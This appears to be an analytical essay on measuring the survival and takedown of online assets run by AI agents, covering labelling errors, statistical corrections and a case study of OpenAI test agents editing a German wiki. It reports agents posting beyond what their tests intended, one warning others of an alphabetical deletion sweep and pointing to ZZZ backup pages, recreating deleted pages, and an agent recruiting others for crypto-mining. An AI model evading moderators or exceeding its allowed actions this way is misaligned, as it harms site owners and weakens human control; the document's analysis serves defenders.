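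The researchers put text on a website, hidden from people viewing the page, that described a messaging service where agents could ask for help. Messages began to arrive on 7 October. One sender said it was checking map information but declined to describe its system, citing security concerns. This is fairly strong evidence that the senders were agents. A person could have found the text in the page's code and written such messages, but it is hard to see why anyone would. The researchers answered the senders' questions, so from then on they were influencing the activity they were studying.

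The researchers traced all 17 of the message inboxes they inspected to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, but they couldn't determine which models the agents used. A source familiar with Tencent's work told them that the activity came from tests of third-party models rather than Tencent's own model, Hunyuan. Tencent also attributed the activity to external model testing and acknowledged that some agents had browsed websites in unintended ways.

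If that explanation is right, somebody approved the tests but not everything the agents did during them. TechRadar reports that the agents were last active on 8 October and had not returned by 14 October. The tests may have finished, or somebody may have stopped them, so nobody should count their inactivity as a successful takedown.

People were behind the agent that visited Symantec's honeypot, but nobody knows how many. The agent had not escaped anyone's control, although TechRadar's headline called it "rogue" and mentioned a "Skynet mode". According to the article, it was recruiting other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. The 127,000 requests to the honeypot could have come from one group using many addresses or from many groups with copies of the same software. Counting requests can't show which, so it can't show how many operations there are to take down.

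People can also pass for agents. The social network Moltbook officially admitted only agents, and humans were just "welcome to observe". Csernatoni and Pawlak write that a misconfigured database exposed authentication tokens for 1.5 million Moltbook accounts. Such a token works like a password for software, so anyone who copied one could probably have posted under an agent's name. Owners could also have told their agents exactly what to post.

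The ratio of about ninety Moltbook accounts to each human operator shows that people owned the accounts, but not how often they steered them. An owner of ninety agents might have dictated every post or none. A researcher who treats every account as an agent-run asset will therefore include an unknown number of human-run ones, and one who treats every account as human-run because a person owns it will misclassify any that agents ran on their own.

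The label "self-sustaining rogue agent" is the hardest to justify because it requires evidence that nobody is in control. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near resources such an agent would need, such as computing power, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A visit to a decoy would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the agent was rogue, since a criminal's agent would need the same resources. The researchers describe telling highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it as an unsolved problem.

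A failed search for an operator is only weak evidence that none exists. If investigators label every agent without a known operator as rogue, the category will fill up with cases like the one on Tencent's servers, at least until somebody explains them. It is safer to record "operator unknown" and to note how confident the investigators are in each of the four answers, much as Cable and colleagues graded their evidence of agent activity. A later discovery about the operator then changes only one entry in the record.

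## How wrong labels change survival estimates

Even careful investigators get some labels wrong, so a group of assets labelled "agent-run" usually contains some that people or scripts operate. Let p be the share of those labels that are right. If S_A(t) is the survival function of agent-run assets and S_H(t) that of human-run ones (counting scripts as human-run), then the survival function of the labelled group is

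S_L(t) = p S_A(t) + (1 − p) S_H(t)

Mean lifetimes combine in the same way. The formula holds when labelling errors don't depend on lifetime, because the correctly labelled agents are then typical of all agents, and the wrongly labelled human-run assets are typical of all human-run assets.

### The effect of the base rate

The share p depends on the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) of the labelling, and on the *base rate* π, the share of all assets that agents run:

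p = π Se / (π Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

Suppose sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%, and that agent-run assets last 20 days on average and human-run ones 5 days. Out of 10,000 assets:

| Base rate | Agent-run assets labelled correctly | Human-run assets labelled "agent-run" | p | Average lifetime of labelled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 12.1 days |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 18.6 days |

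If the base rate rises from 1% to 10% in a year, the labelled group's average lifetime rises by more than half. A defender might well conclude that agents had become harder to remove, even though neither kind of asset lasts longer than before. Medical researchers face the same problem when they sort patients into groups with a good and a bad outlook, and *Why comparing survival curves between two prognostic subgroups may be misleading* (2016) warns them to take the base rate into account.

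Wrong labels also change the shape of the survival curve. Suppose agent-run assets always end at a rate of 5% a day and human-run ones at 20% a day. At the 1% base rate, the hazard of the group labelled agent-run starts at 12.9% a day and falls to 5.8% by day 20, because the mislabelled human-run assets end sooner and leave mostly agent-run ones. Agents therefore seem to get better at avoiding removal as they age.

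Wrong labels also make regression harder. The usual model for comparing hazards, David Cox's 1972 model, assumes that the ratio between two groups' hazards stays constant over time. Wan, Titman and Jaki (2017), in *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data*, point out that if the ratio is constant for the true groups, it generally won't be for the labelled ones. Fitting a Cox model to the labelled groups and adjusting the result afterwards therefore doesn't work.

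### Two studies of pancreatic cancer

Researchers often use "pancreatic cancer" to mean pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, its most common and most lethal form. Falk, Andersson and Ansari (2026), in *Reliance on topographical coding alone may overestimate survival in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, measured how this affects survival estimates in a large US cancer registry. They compared all patients whose tumours were recorded as being in the pancreas with those whose tissue type matched ductal adenocarcinoma.

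| Group | Patients | Median survival | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with the site code | 283,465 | 9 months | 12.1% |
| Ductal adenocarcinoma | 233,421 | 8 months | 6.0% |
| Other tumours | 50,044 | 27 months | 40.4% |

The site code was right for 82.3% of patients when used as a label for ductal adenocarcinoma. The mixture formula gives a five-year survival of 0.823 × 6.0% + 0.177 × 40.4%, or 12.1%, which matches the registry. The wrong labels doubled estimated five-year survival but added only a month to the median. Among patients who had surgery, 73% of the labels were right, and the wrong ones raised estimated five-year survival from 21.0% to 35.3%. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that the tissue codes may also contain errors, so the 6.0% might not be exact.

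Nearly every case at the far end of a survival curve can be mislabeled. Alanen and Joensuu (1993), in *Long-term survival after pancreatic adenocarcinoma*, studied 5,837 Finnish patients diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, of whom only 78 had lived for five years. For 33 of the 78, no tissue sample had ever confirmed the diagnosis. When they reviewed the rest, they could confirm only one adenocarcinoma that was clearly in the pancreas and not at its outlet into the intestine.

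The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose a list of 100 "agent-run" servers contains 95 that agents really run and five ordinary servers that somebody forgot about. Each day, 5% of the agent-run servers still running shut down, while the forgotten ones stay up. After 90 days, about one agent-run server is left, along with all five forgotten ones. Anyone who studied the survivors to learn how agents persist would mostly be studying forgotten servers. It makes sense to check the oldest assets first, but correcting labels only among them would bias the rest of the curve, because mislabeled assets that shut down early would stay in the data.

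### Long-lived assets collect more labels

An asset that runs for a month leaves more logs, messages and mistakes to examine than one that lasts a day. Investigators are therefore more likely to recognise a long-lived agent, but they also have more opportunities to mistake a long-lived human-run asset for one. The mixture formula no longer holds with the ordinary curves S_A and S_H, because the assets labelled AI-run, whether the label is right or wrong, are unusually long-lived for their kind.

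Suppose there are 1,000 servers, all run by humans. 900 last 2 days and 100 last 32 days, for an average of 5 days. Each day, a detector wrongly labels 0.5% of the remaining servers as agent-run. By the time all the servers are offline, it has labelled about 9 of the short-lived ones and 15 of the long-lived ones. The labelled servers lasted 20.7 days on average and the others 4.6. From these false labels, the defender reports that agent-run servers last more than four times as long as human-run ones.

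### Time before the label

The error in that example comes from adding the time before a server was labelled to the agent's survival time. The same immortality bias arises when defenders ignore late discovery. Epidemiologists call the time before the label *immortal time*. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes a study that linked a diagnosis of skin cancer to a lower risk of death from any cause. Critics of the study pointed out that people had to live long enough to be diagnosed.

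One remedy is delayed entry, with the age at labelling as the entry age. On day 2 of the example, about ten labelled servers are at risk and nine of them end, so estimated survival falls to 10%. The other labelled servers all end on day 32. The estimated average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 days, which is correct.

The other remedy is a *time-varying label*. Each server counts as unlabelled until the day it is labelled and as labelled from then on, and the defender compares the hazards of labelled and unlabelled servers of the same age. On day 2, nine of the ten labelled servers end, and so do 891 of the 990 unlabelled ones. The hazard is 90% in both groups, so the false difference disappears.

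Labelled and unlabelled servers need to be compared at the same age. Dividing all endings by all running time, regardless of age, gives 24 endings in 264 labelled server-days, or 9% a day, and 976 in 4,736 unlabelled server-days, or 21% a day. Labelled servers still seem much more durable, because most of the labelled time comes from the middle and end of long lives. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* gives a related warning about Poisson regression, which is commonly used to handle immortal time and assumes a constant event rate.

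A study of joint replacements shows how large this bias can be in practice. Lalmohamed, van Staa and colleagues (2016), in *Statins and Risk of Lower Limb Revision Surgery*, asked whether patients who took statins, which lower cholesterol, were less likely to need their implant replaced. Many patients started statins long after the operation. The unadjusted British figures depend heavily on what happens to the years in between:

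| Time before the first prescription | Rate among users, per 10,000 person-years | Rate among non-users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as statin use | 34.9 | 68.7 | 0.51 |
| Left out | 49.7 | 68.7 | 0.72 |
| Counted as non-use | 49.7 | 55.0 | 0.90 |

Every row has the same number of operations and differs only in where about 89,000 person-years are assigned. Lalmohamed and colleagues adjusted the combined British and Danish data for age, illness and other medicines and got ratios of 0.36, 0.65 and 0.90, the first of which would make statins look remarkably effective at treating failing implants.

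A survival curve for assets labelled as agent-run can leave out the time before each asset was labelled. But when those assets are compared with unlabelled ones, that time belongs to the unlabelled group, and leaving it out makes the unlabelled assets seem shorter-lived than they are.

When label dates are unreliable, defenders can use a *landmark analysis*. They choose an age, such as ten days, sort the assets still running by their label at that age, and measure survival from there. *Cutaneous immune-related adverse events independently predict overall survival* did this for lung cancer patients who developed skin reactions to their treatment, with a landmark at 2.2 months. Patients whose reactions came later stayed in the group without reactions. The method also excludes assets that stopped running before the landmark, which could be most of the servers.

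None of these remedies corrects a wrong label. In the example without agents, the corrected average of 5 days is accurate, but only for human-run servers.

### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to correct for wrong labels is to check some of them against better evidence, such as a provider's logs. If investigators check a random 60 of the 189 labelled assets in the 1% example and find that 29 are agent-run, p is about 48%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 61%. Nearly all the unlabelled assets are human-run, so investigators can use the unlabelled average of 5 days as the human-run average. The mixture formula then gives an average lifetime of about 20 days for agent-run assets, or between 17 and 25 days over the interval for p.

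The sample has to be random, because p among the assets still running can be quite different from p in the whole group. Investigators will be tempted to check the running assets because the evidence is fresh.

Checking labelled assets does not show how many agents the detector missed. In the example, the 9,811 unlabelled assets include ten missed agents, so a random check of 200 would probably find none. Estimating sensitivity requires known agents, such as the planted test servers that can also be used to measure discovery.

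### The Rogan-Gladen formula

The correction for missed and false links in reappearance rates also works for labels. If defenders know the sensitivity and specificity, they can use it to estimate the base rate from the share of assets labelled agent-run. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978:

π = (labelled share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, 1.89% of assets have the label, so π = (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 1%. The earlier formula then gives p = 0.476, so the agents' average lifetime is (12.14 − 0.524 × 5) / 0.476 = 20 days.

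The corrected estimate is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity, which an earlier study estimated from just 32 women without HIV.

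A later extension applies the formula at every point on a survival curve. If F_W(t) is the recorded share of deaths by time t, the corrected share is

F(t) = (F_W(t) − b(t)) / (a(t) − b(t))

Here a(t) is the share of people dead by time t whom the records show as dead by then, and b(t) is the share of people alive at time t whom the records wrongly show as dead. *Risk functions with outcome measurement error* (Edwards, Cole and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,764 people entering HIV care in North Carolina. Matching names and birth dates to death certificates identified 214 deaths, while a thorough review found 432. The researchers then acted as if they had the thorough results for only a random tenth of the patients.

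| Method | Ten-year risk of death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough review of everyone | 13.7% | 12.5% to 15.0% |
| Matched records, uncorrected | 6.9% | 6.0% to 7.8% |
| Random tenth alone | 10.8% | 7.3% to 14.3% |
| Matched records, corrected | 13.4% | 7.2% to 19.7% |

In the random tenth, the matching had found 17 of 33 deaths, with no false positives, so the correction divides 6.9% by 17/33. A register that misses half of all takedowns would need the same kind of correction. The corrected figure is close to the true value, but its interval is more than twelve points wide; the uncorrected interval is narrow but excludes the true value.

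More complicated errors require larger samples. In simulations with both missed and false deaths, this version of the correction was more biased than no correction until the checked sample reached about 1,000. A version that assumed constant error rates did better. Both performed poorly when the thorough check was unreliable. That is a real danger for agents, because even a provider's logs can be misleading about who was in charge.

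### Wrong labels on endings

A similar correction works when investigators mislabel how an asset ended. In the competing-risks example, hosts took down 40 of 100 servers and agents abandoned another 40. Suppose investigators record 10% of the takedowns as abandonment and 25% of the abandoned servers as taken down. The records then show 36 + 10 = 46 takedowns and 34 abandonments. Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos (2015), in *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation*, give a formula for recovering the true share. If a is the error rate for takedowns and b the rate for abandonments,

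F₁ = [(1 − b) × recorded takedowns − b × recorded abandonments] / (1 − a − b)

That is (0.75 × 46% − 0.25 × 34%) / 0.65, or 40%. If investigators make errors in only one direction, the direction of the bias is clear. HIV clinics, for example, often count patients who died without the clinic's knowledge as having left care, so they overestimate how many leave. If investigators make errors in both directions, the bias can go either way, or the errors can cancel out.

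Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos also show that the records limit how large the error rates can be. Here, 46 of the 80 endings are recorded as takedowns, so b must be below 46/80, or 57.5%, and a below 42.5%. These limits are wide, but they rule out some guesses.

### Weighting and mixture fitting

Defenders can give each asset a probability of being agent-run and count it as that fraction of an asset, instead of treating each label as certain. This helps only if the probabilities differ between assets. If every labelled asset gets a weight of 48%, the weighted survival curve is identical to the unweighted one.

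An asset's own lifetime is one source of information. For an asset that ended at age t, the probability that an agent ran it is

w = p f_A(t) / [p f_A(t) + (1 − p) f_H(t)]

where f_A and f_H are the densities of lifetimes for the two kinds. For an asset that is still running, S_A and S_H take their place. With constant hazards of 5% and 20% a day and p at 48%, a labelled asset that ended after 3 days has a 26% chance of being agent-run, while one that lasted 30 days has a 95% chance.

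The defenders don't know the two lifetime distributions in advance, so they estimate them by *expectation-maximisation*. They start with a guess, calculate w for every asset, re-estimate both distributions using these weights, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Wan and colleagues use this method with a Cox model for each true group. They reanalysed a trial of the drug pazopanib in 343 kidney cancer patients. A blood test had divided the patients into groups with high and low levels of a protein. Assuming that the test had 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, rates taken from an earlier paper, the drug's hazard ratio in the high group moved from 0.51 to 0.43, and the difference between the groups became statistically significant. Wrong labels had probably made the two groups look more alike than they were, but the significance depends on the assumed error rates.

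A model that corrects for wrong labels can't restore the information they destroy. In a simulated trial with 500 patients per arm, the chance of detecting a modest difference between groups was 43% with perfect labels. It fell to 17% when sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, even though the model used the correct error rates.

Defenders who don't know their error rates can try to fit the mixture from lifetimes alone, but this is risky. A two-group model fitted to the 1,000 human-run servers from the earlier example would correctly find that a tenth are long-lived. Labeling that tenth "agent-run" would be a guess that defenders couldn't check from the lifetimes.

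### Multiple imputation

*Multiple imputation* treats the true label as a missing value. Investigators use a checked sample to model how the true label depends on the detector's label, the lifetime and other features. They then fill in the unknown labels with random draws from that model, repeating this to make perhaps 20 complete datasets. They analyse each dataset as usual and average the results to get the final estimate.

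The spread between the datasets shows how much uncertainty comes from the labels. Suppose five datasets give average agent lifetimes of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 days, each with a standard error of 2 days. The variance within datasets is 4, and the variance between them is 2.5. Donald Rubin's rule for M datasets multiplies the variance between datasets by (1 + 1/M) and adds the result to the variance within them. The total is 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7, which gives a standard error of 2.6 days.

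The model has to include lifetime. Otherwise the imputed agents are a random selection from the labelled assets, and their average lifetime will be close to the uncorrected 12.1 days. The method also assumes that the checked assets resemble unchecked ones with the same recorded features. That assumption fails if the best-hidden agents never produce enough evidence for a check.

### A range of error rates

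Defenders who can't measure the error rates well can publish results for several plausible values. The table uses the observed data from the 1% example and a sensitivity of 90%, and varies only the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate | p | Estimated average agent lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 12 days |
| 99.5% | 1.6% | 74% | 15 days |
| 99% | 1.0% | 48% | 20 days |
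| 98.5% | 0.4% | 21% | 39 days |
| 98.2% | 0.1% | 5% | 152 days |
| 98% | Below zero | None | None |

The last row is impossible, because a specificity of 98% would produce more false labels than there are labels. Some software replaces a negative base rate with zero, which hides the warning that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The estimated lifetime nearly doubles between specificities of 99% and 98.5%. Few detectors have specificity estimates that precise. Even if a detector labelled none of 300 known human-run servers as agent-run, its true specificity could be as low as 99%.

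### Error rates that drift and cases nobody can confirm

*From case counts to probability sampling* notes that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is unbiased in large samples if the test's accuracy stays constant. The accuracy of agent detection will probably change. Newer models are better at ignoring planted text, which lowers sensitivity, and ordinary software may come to behave more like an agent, which lowers specificity.

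Suppose a detector's specificity falls from 99% to 98% while 1% of assets are still agent-run. Out of 10,000 assets, the detector now labels 288 as agent-run instead of 189, and the labelled group's average lifetime falls from 12.1 days to 9.7. A defender who corrects these figures with last year's error rates will estimate that 2.1% of assets are agent-run and that they last 12 days on average. The true figures are still 1% and 20 days, so the number of agents will appear to have doubled and their average lifetime to have fallen by 40%.

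Rerunning the detector on an archive of old cases can't reveal this problem, because the archive contains last year's agents and software. Investigators need a new sample of checked cases from each period they want to compare.

Without any confirmed agents, nobody can measure sensitivity directly. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that investigators can estimate it by applying two imperfect tests to two populations with different base rates. The results supply six independent numbers, just enough to estimate two base rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. But the method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that the tests make their errors independently. An agent that hides well would probably evade both tests, so the method would overestimate their sensitivity.

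Among assets labelled as self-sustaining rogue agents, the share that really are rogue agents, p, may be zero. If investigators check 50 of these assets and confirm none, p could still be as high as 6%. If 11% of the labelled group is still running after 30 days, any rogue agents in the group could all be among the survivors, or they could all have stopped on the first day. The group's survival curve therefore puts no limit on how long rogue agents last.

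## A case with public records: AI agents on a German wiki in 2026

The nearest thing to a public dataset of agent-run assets with known lifetimes comes from DSE wiki, a German site for programmers that is about 25 years old. Agents left thousands of posts there, after a decade in which the site had received only 20 edits. The wiki's software kept a dated record of edits and deletions. Four researchers from the Nightingale Collective recovered that record with the operator's help and released it with their report in September 2026.

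The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that each agent had to answer a series of questions from public statistics websites. Many agents got the same questions at different times, so an agent on its fourth question could leave answers on the wiki for one still on its second.

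| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit another public wiki |
| 24 May | First successful edits on DSE wiki, mostly lists of links |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and starts to clean up |
| 16 June | Edits jump, reaching about 13,000 over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent warns that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order |
| 21 June | Network addresses belonging to OpenAI's offices first visit the wiki |
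| 22 June | The agents stop |
| 1–2 July | A brief return, on a different topic |
| Late August | The researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | They publish their report and the data |

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the date of the first clean-up, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* gives the date of the discovery. The rest comes from the investigators' report.

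This case is only a partial model of rogue infrastructure. The assets are pages on somebody else's site, which cost the agents nothing and stay up until somebody deletes them, whereas a rented server goes down when nobody pays for it. The pages' lifetimes therefore mostly measure how fast a volunteer could delete them. The agents ran on their developer's infrastructure, in temporary environments that closed after the last question. There is no evidence that they paid for computing power, copied themselves or kept running after the test.

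### Discovery

The time to discovery depends on whose discovery is counted. Counting from 24 May, the moderator noticed the agents after 9 days, OpenAI's staff after at most 28, and the public after 103. A dataset with a single "discovered" column has room for only one of these dates, and a correction for late discovery would give different results depending on which one was recorded. For page lifetimes, the moderator's date is the relevant one because nobody else was removing pages.

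The record is incomplete. The investigators attribute about 17,000 edits on DSE wiki to agents, but De Marzo and colleagues count 13,372 stored revisions for the largest wiki in the release, about a fifth fewer. The site doesn't keep edits under 64 characters, which probably explains part of the gap. This rule leaves some short-lived pages out of the record and can make the recorded lifetimes of others too short. For example, if an agent opened a page with a few words and added a long list of links the next day, the page's recorded lifetime would start a day late.

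Other sites turned up within days of the report, and by 10 September the investigators had added ten to it, according to Axios. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July, and some text-sharing sites where they exchanged over 100 messages about a single question on cancer statistics in Iowa. One of the investigators told Nolan that the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report. The operation lasted 39 days on DSE wiki, from first edit to last, or 52 days counting the attempts on other wikis from 11 May, and it may have lasted longer.

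The way the investigators searched also affects which sites are in the data. Willison recounts that they asked an AI model to list kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and then checked each kind, including old wikis. An agent that posted on a kind of site missing from the list had little chance of entering the data, however long its posts stayed up.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found a case itself. On 5 October it reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests, according to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026). Pooling cases like this with those found by volunteers, or by Transluce's searches of public archives, would mix assets with very different chances of discovery.

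### Page lifetimes

De Marzo and colleagues report that the median page was up for about fifteen days from creation to deletion. But among pages with at least two edits, the median time between the first and last edit by agents was only about an hour. The median username was active for two hours. From the same data, one could therefore conclude that agent-run pages last one hour or fifteen days.

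Neither figure measures how long a page was useful, because other agents could still read and use it long after its last edit. The time of the last useful visit would be a better end point, but De Marzo and colleagues point out that nobody logged what agents read.

The choice of start point hardly matters for the thousands of pages that agents created, because creation was the first agent activity, but it matters a great deal for the front page, which existed long before. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) counts 2,327 revisions by 342 agents on what is almost certainly that page. If its lifetime were measured from its creation, it would be by far the longest-lived "agent-run" page in the data. It also has no clear end point, because the moderator couldn't delete it and instead restored its old text at least nine times. Counting each stretch of agent text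 as a separate asset would give at least nine short lifetimes instead of one misleadingly long one.

The fifteen-day median covers only pages with a recorded deletion. This makes little difference now because the moderator eventually deleted almost every page, but it would have mattered a lot on 22 June, when only 292 of 4,024 pages (7%) had been deleted and not recreated. Agents had created most of the pages within the previous week, so the average completed lifetime on that date would have been a few days. A Kaplan-Meier curve would have included the other 93% as censored cases, but with so few deletions it might not have fallen to 50%, which is needed to estimate the median.

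Nobody appears to have published a full survival curve for these pages, although the release contains the necessary columns. The revision file has the time of each save, which gives the start of a page's lifetime. The event file has the time of each deletion, and the page name links the two files. A page with no deletion counts as censored on the last day the log covers, and a recreated page starts a new lifetime.

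Such a curve would measure how long agent-written pages survived on a neglected wiki with one volunteer moderator, not how long the agents ran, how long they found a page useful, or how long a hidden server would last.

### What ended the pages and what ended the activity

The moderator deleted an average of about 100 pages a day, against almost 400 new ones, according to *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), a Russian news article on the investigators' report. Most of the deletions must have come after the agents had gone, because a week at that rate would have removed more than the 292 pages missing on 22 June. Murtuza counts 5,217 deletions in the release, which would take 52 days at 100 a day.

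The agents stopped while 93% of the pages were still up, so deletion can't explain why. The investigators think OpenAI intervened, since its staff seem to have first visited the wiki a day earlier. That is the most likely explanation, but the batch of tests could also have finished on schedule, and only OpenAI's logs could show which happened.

In a takedown dataset, a page's deletion and the end of agents' use of it are separate events. By 22 June, the cumulative incidence of deletion was about 7%, and agents had stopped using the other pages for reasons other than deletion. A register that recorded only deletion dates would eventually show a takedown for nearly every page, with a median of fifteen days, making it look as though the moderator had ended an operation that was already over.

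Murtuza's analysis of the deletions has a similar problem. It compares the number of edits to each page in the seven days before and after a deletion. Edits fell by an average of 0.6 per page, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, and Murtuza takes this to mean that deletion suppressed further activity more often than it provoked a response. But agents had usually finished with a page after an hour, and most deletions came after they had left the wiki, so editing would have fallen anyway. The p-value rules out chance but not this explanation. A fairer test would compare each deleted page with pages of the same age that were still up on the same day, using only deletions before 22 June.

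### Deletion in alphabetical order

One agent noticed that a page's lifetime depended on its name. On 19 June it posted that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and pointed readers to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose agents create 400 pages a day for a week, with names spread evenly through the alphabet, and the moderator deletes 100 a day until all 2,800 are gone on day 28.

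| Order of deletion | Average lifetime, all pages | Names in the first quarter of the alphabet | Names at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest page first | 10.5 days | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Alphabetical | 10.5 days | Almost zero | 24.5 days |

When deleting pages in alphabetical order, the moderator can just keep up with the first quarter of the alphabet while the agents are posting, and reaches the Zs on the last day. The overall average is the same in both rows because the same number of pages are standing on any given day. Moving a page to the end of the alphabet keeps it up for longer, but the moderator deletes another page sooner. If agents add backup pages without removing the originals, the average also rises, because the moderator has more to delete.

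The order of deletion could easily mislead anyone comparing groups of pages. Agents named many pages after the source of the question, such as DataUSA or the OECD. If the moderator worked from A to Z, DataUSA pages would tend to disappear before OECD pages of the same age, and an analyst might conclude that one set of agents was better at persisting. Comparing only pages with similar names would avoid this. The deletion dates in the release should show how closely the moderator kept to alphabetical order.

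### Recreated pages, backups and the July return

The release links some reappearances directly to the deletions they followed. Murtuza found 62 revisions linked this way, made under 53 usernames. The same moderator made all of those deletions.

The reappearance rate depends on which deletions could have led to a return. Murtuza matched 3,969 of the 5,217 deletions to a page with an edit history, and the 62 recreations are 1.6% of that number. But most of those deletions came when hardly any agents were left to recreate pages. If all 62 recreations happened by 22 June, on different pages that then stayed up, those pages would be added to the 292 that had been deleted and not recreated by then. The rate would be 62 out of 354, or about 18%, which is about eleven times as high.

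The 62 links are good evidence that a page came back, but weaker evidence that anyone was trying to restore it. Murtuza writes that the 53 agents "returned", but De Marzo and colleagues found that agents remembered nothing from one run to the next, and the median username was active for only two hours. The agent that recreated a page was therefore probably not the one that first wrote it. Agents also found pages partly by guessing their names, so one could have recreated a deleted page without knowing that it had existed.

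Agents made the ZZZ backups before the moderator reached the originals, so the backups are surviving copies rather than returns. A survival metric should still include them, because the content remained available after the takedown. The links in the release concern recreated pages, so they presumably miss content that survived under another name.

The July edits came nine days after the agents stopped and were on a different topic, so whether they count as a return depends on how an operation is defined. They do if an operation means one developer's agents using one site. If it means one set of test questions, the June operation never came back, and July was a new one on the same wiki. An analyst who treated any gap in edits of under two weeks as a pause would record neither a stop nor a return. The agents on the chemistry wiki were also active at some point between May and July, so agents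 may have been editing elsewhere during the nine-day gap on DSE wiki.

### Attribution

The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was strong before the company confirmed it, but not because so many of them named OpenAI. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to the company, according to Outlook Business. De Marzo and colleagues show that agents largely copied their names from one another. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained the word "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Among the agents that worked on test questions, only 6% of the words in a new name had never appeared in an earlier one. A few early names could have set the pattern, so a thousand names containing "OpenAI" are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent statements would be.

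The network addresses are better evidence, but less specific. The investigators traced 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies rent. The visits from OpenAI's own offices, just before the agents stopped, are much more specific evidence. OpenAI at first told Reuters that it couldn't meaningfully respond to a report it hadn't seen. Axios reported that within a week OpenAI had acknowledged the German wiki case but none of the other sites, and that most of those sites hadn't been traced to any company.

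Agents were also unusually easy to tell from people on DSE wiki, because its human users made about two edits a year and almost any burst of activity had to come from something else. The same evidence would be less reliable on a busy site, where even a small error rate can produce more false detections than true ones.

The released data can't be used to measure that error rate, because it leaves out the ordinary human edits that the same criteria might have mislabelled. The investigators removed those edits to protect privacy and kept only what they believed came from agents, along with the moderators' clean-up. The number of agents is also uncertain. De Marzo and colleagues count 3,099 usernames after removing the accounts flagged as human, but an agent could rename itself, and several could share a generic name.

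### The minimum record for a takedown dataset

Even a good record can give wrong answers if its names or formats are inconsistent. Murtuza's first attempt to match deletions to pages found no matches because one file listed a page as "--help" and another listed it as "dse/--help". Fixing the names matched 3,969 deletions and left 1,248 unmatched. An analyst who didn't notice the problem would have treated the deleted pages as still running. In one of Murtuza's test files, the software also silently discarded three of 903 valid timestamps because their format differed slightly from the rest.

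A takedown dataset needs at least the following fields:

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Type of asset, and one identifier used in every file | Removals that match no asset, so that the asset seems to be still running |
| Creation date and first agent activity, as separate dates | Counting years under a previous owner as time under an agent |
| Date of discovery, and who or what made it | Counting an asset as at risk before anyone could have recorded its end, and mistaking a new detector for a trend |
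| Time and result of every check | False precision about the end date, and short outages recorded as takedowns |
| Status of every known asset on the closing date | Averages that leave out the assets still running |
| Cause of the ending, who was responsible, and the evidence | Crediting defenders with an abandonment or a developer's intervention |
| Dates of any warnings, and the order in which defenders worked | Treating agents that fled a removal as if they had left by chance, and mistaking a page's place in the queue for persistence |
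| Operation the asset belongs to, with confidence in the link | Linkage errors, and one large operation counted as many |
| First activity on each replacement asset | Surviving copies counted as returns |
| Whether an agent was in control, how much a person directed it, whose it was and who approved, each with a date and a confidence level | Human-run assets in the agent-run group, and time before the label counted as an agent's survival |
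| What the source fails to keep | Short-lived assets that disappear without anyone knowing they are missing |

Every date should include a time zone and, where the exact moment is unknown, the earliest and latest it could have been.

Defenders have to record several of these fields as events happen. An edit history can supply a page's creation date months later, as it did for DSE wiki, but it can't show when the moderator first saw a page and decided to leave it for another day, or what an OpenAI employee did on 21 June after looking at the site.
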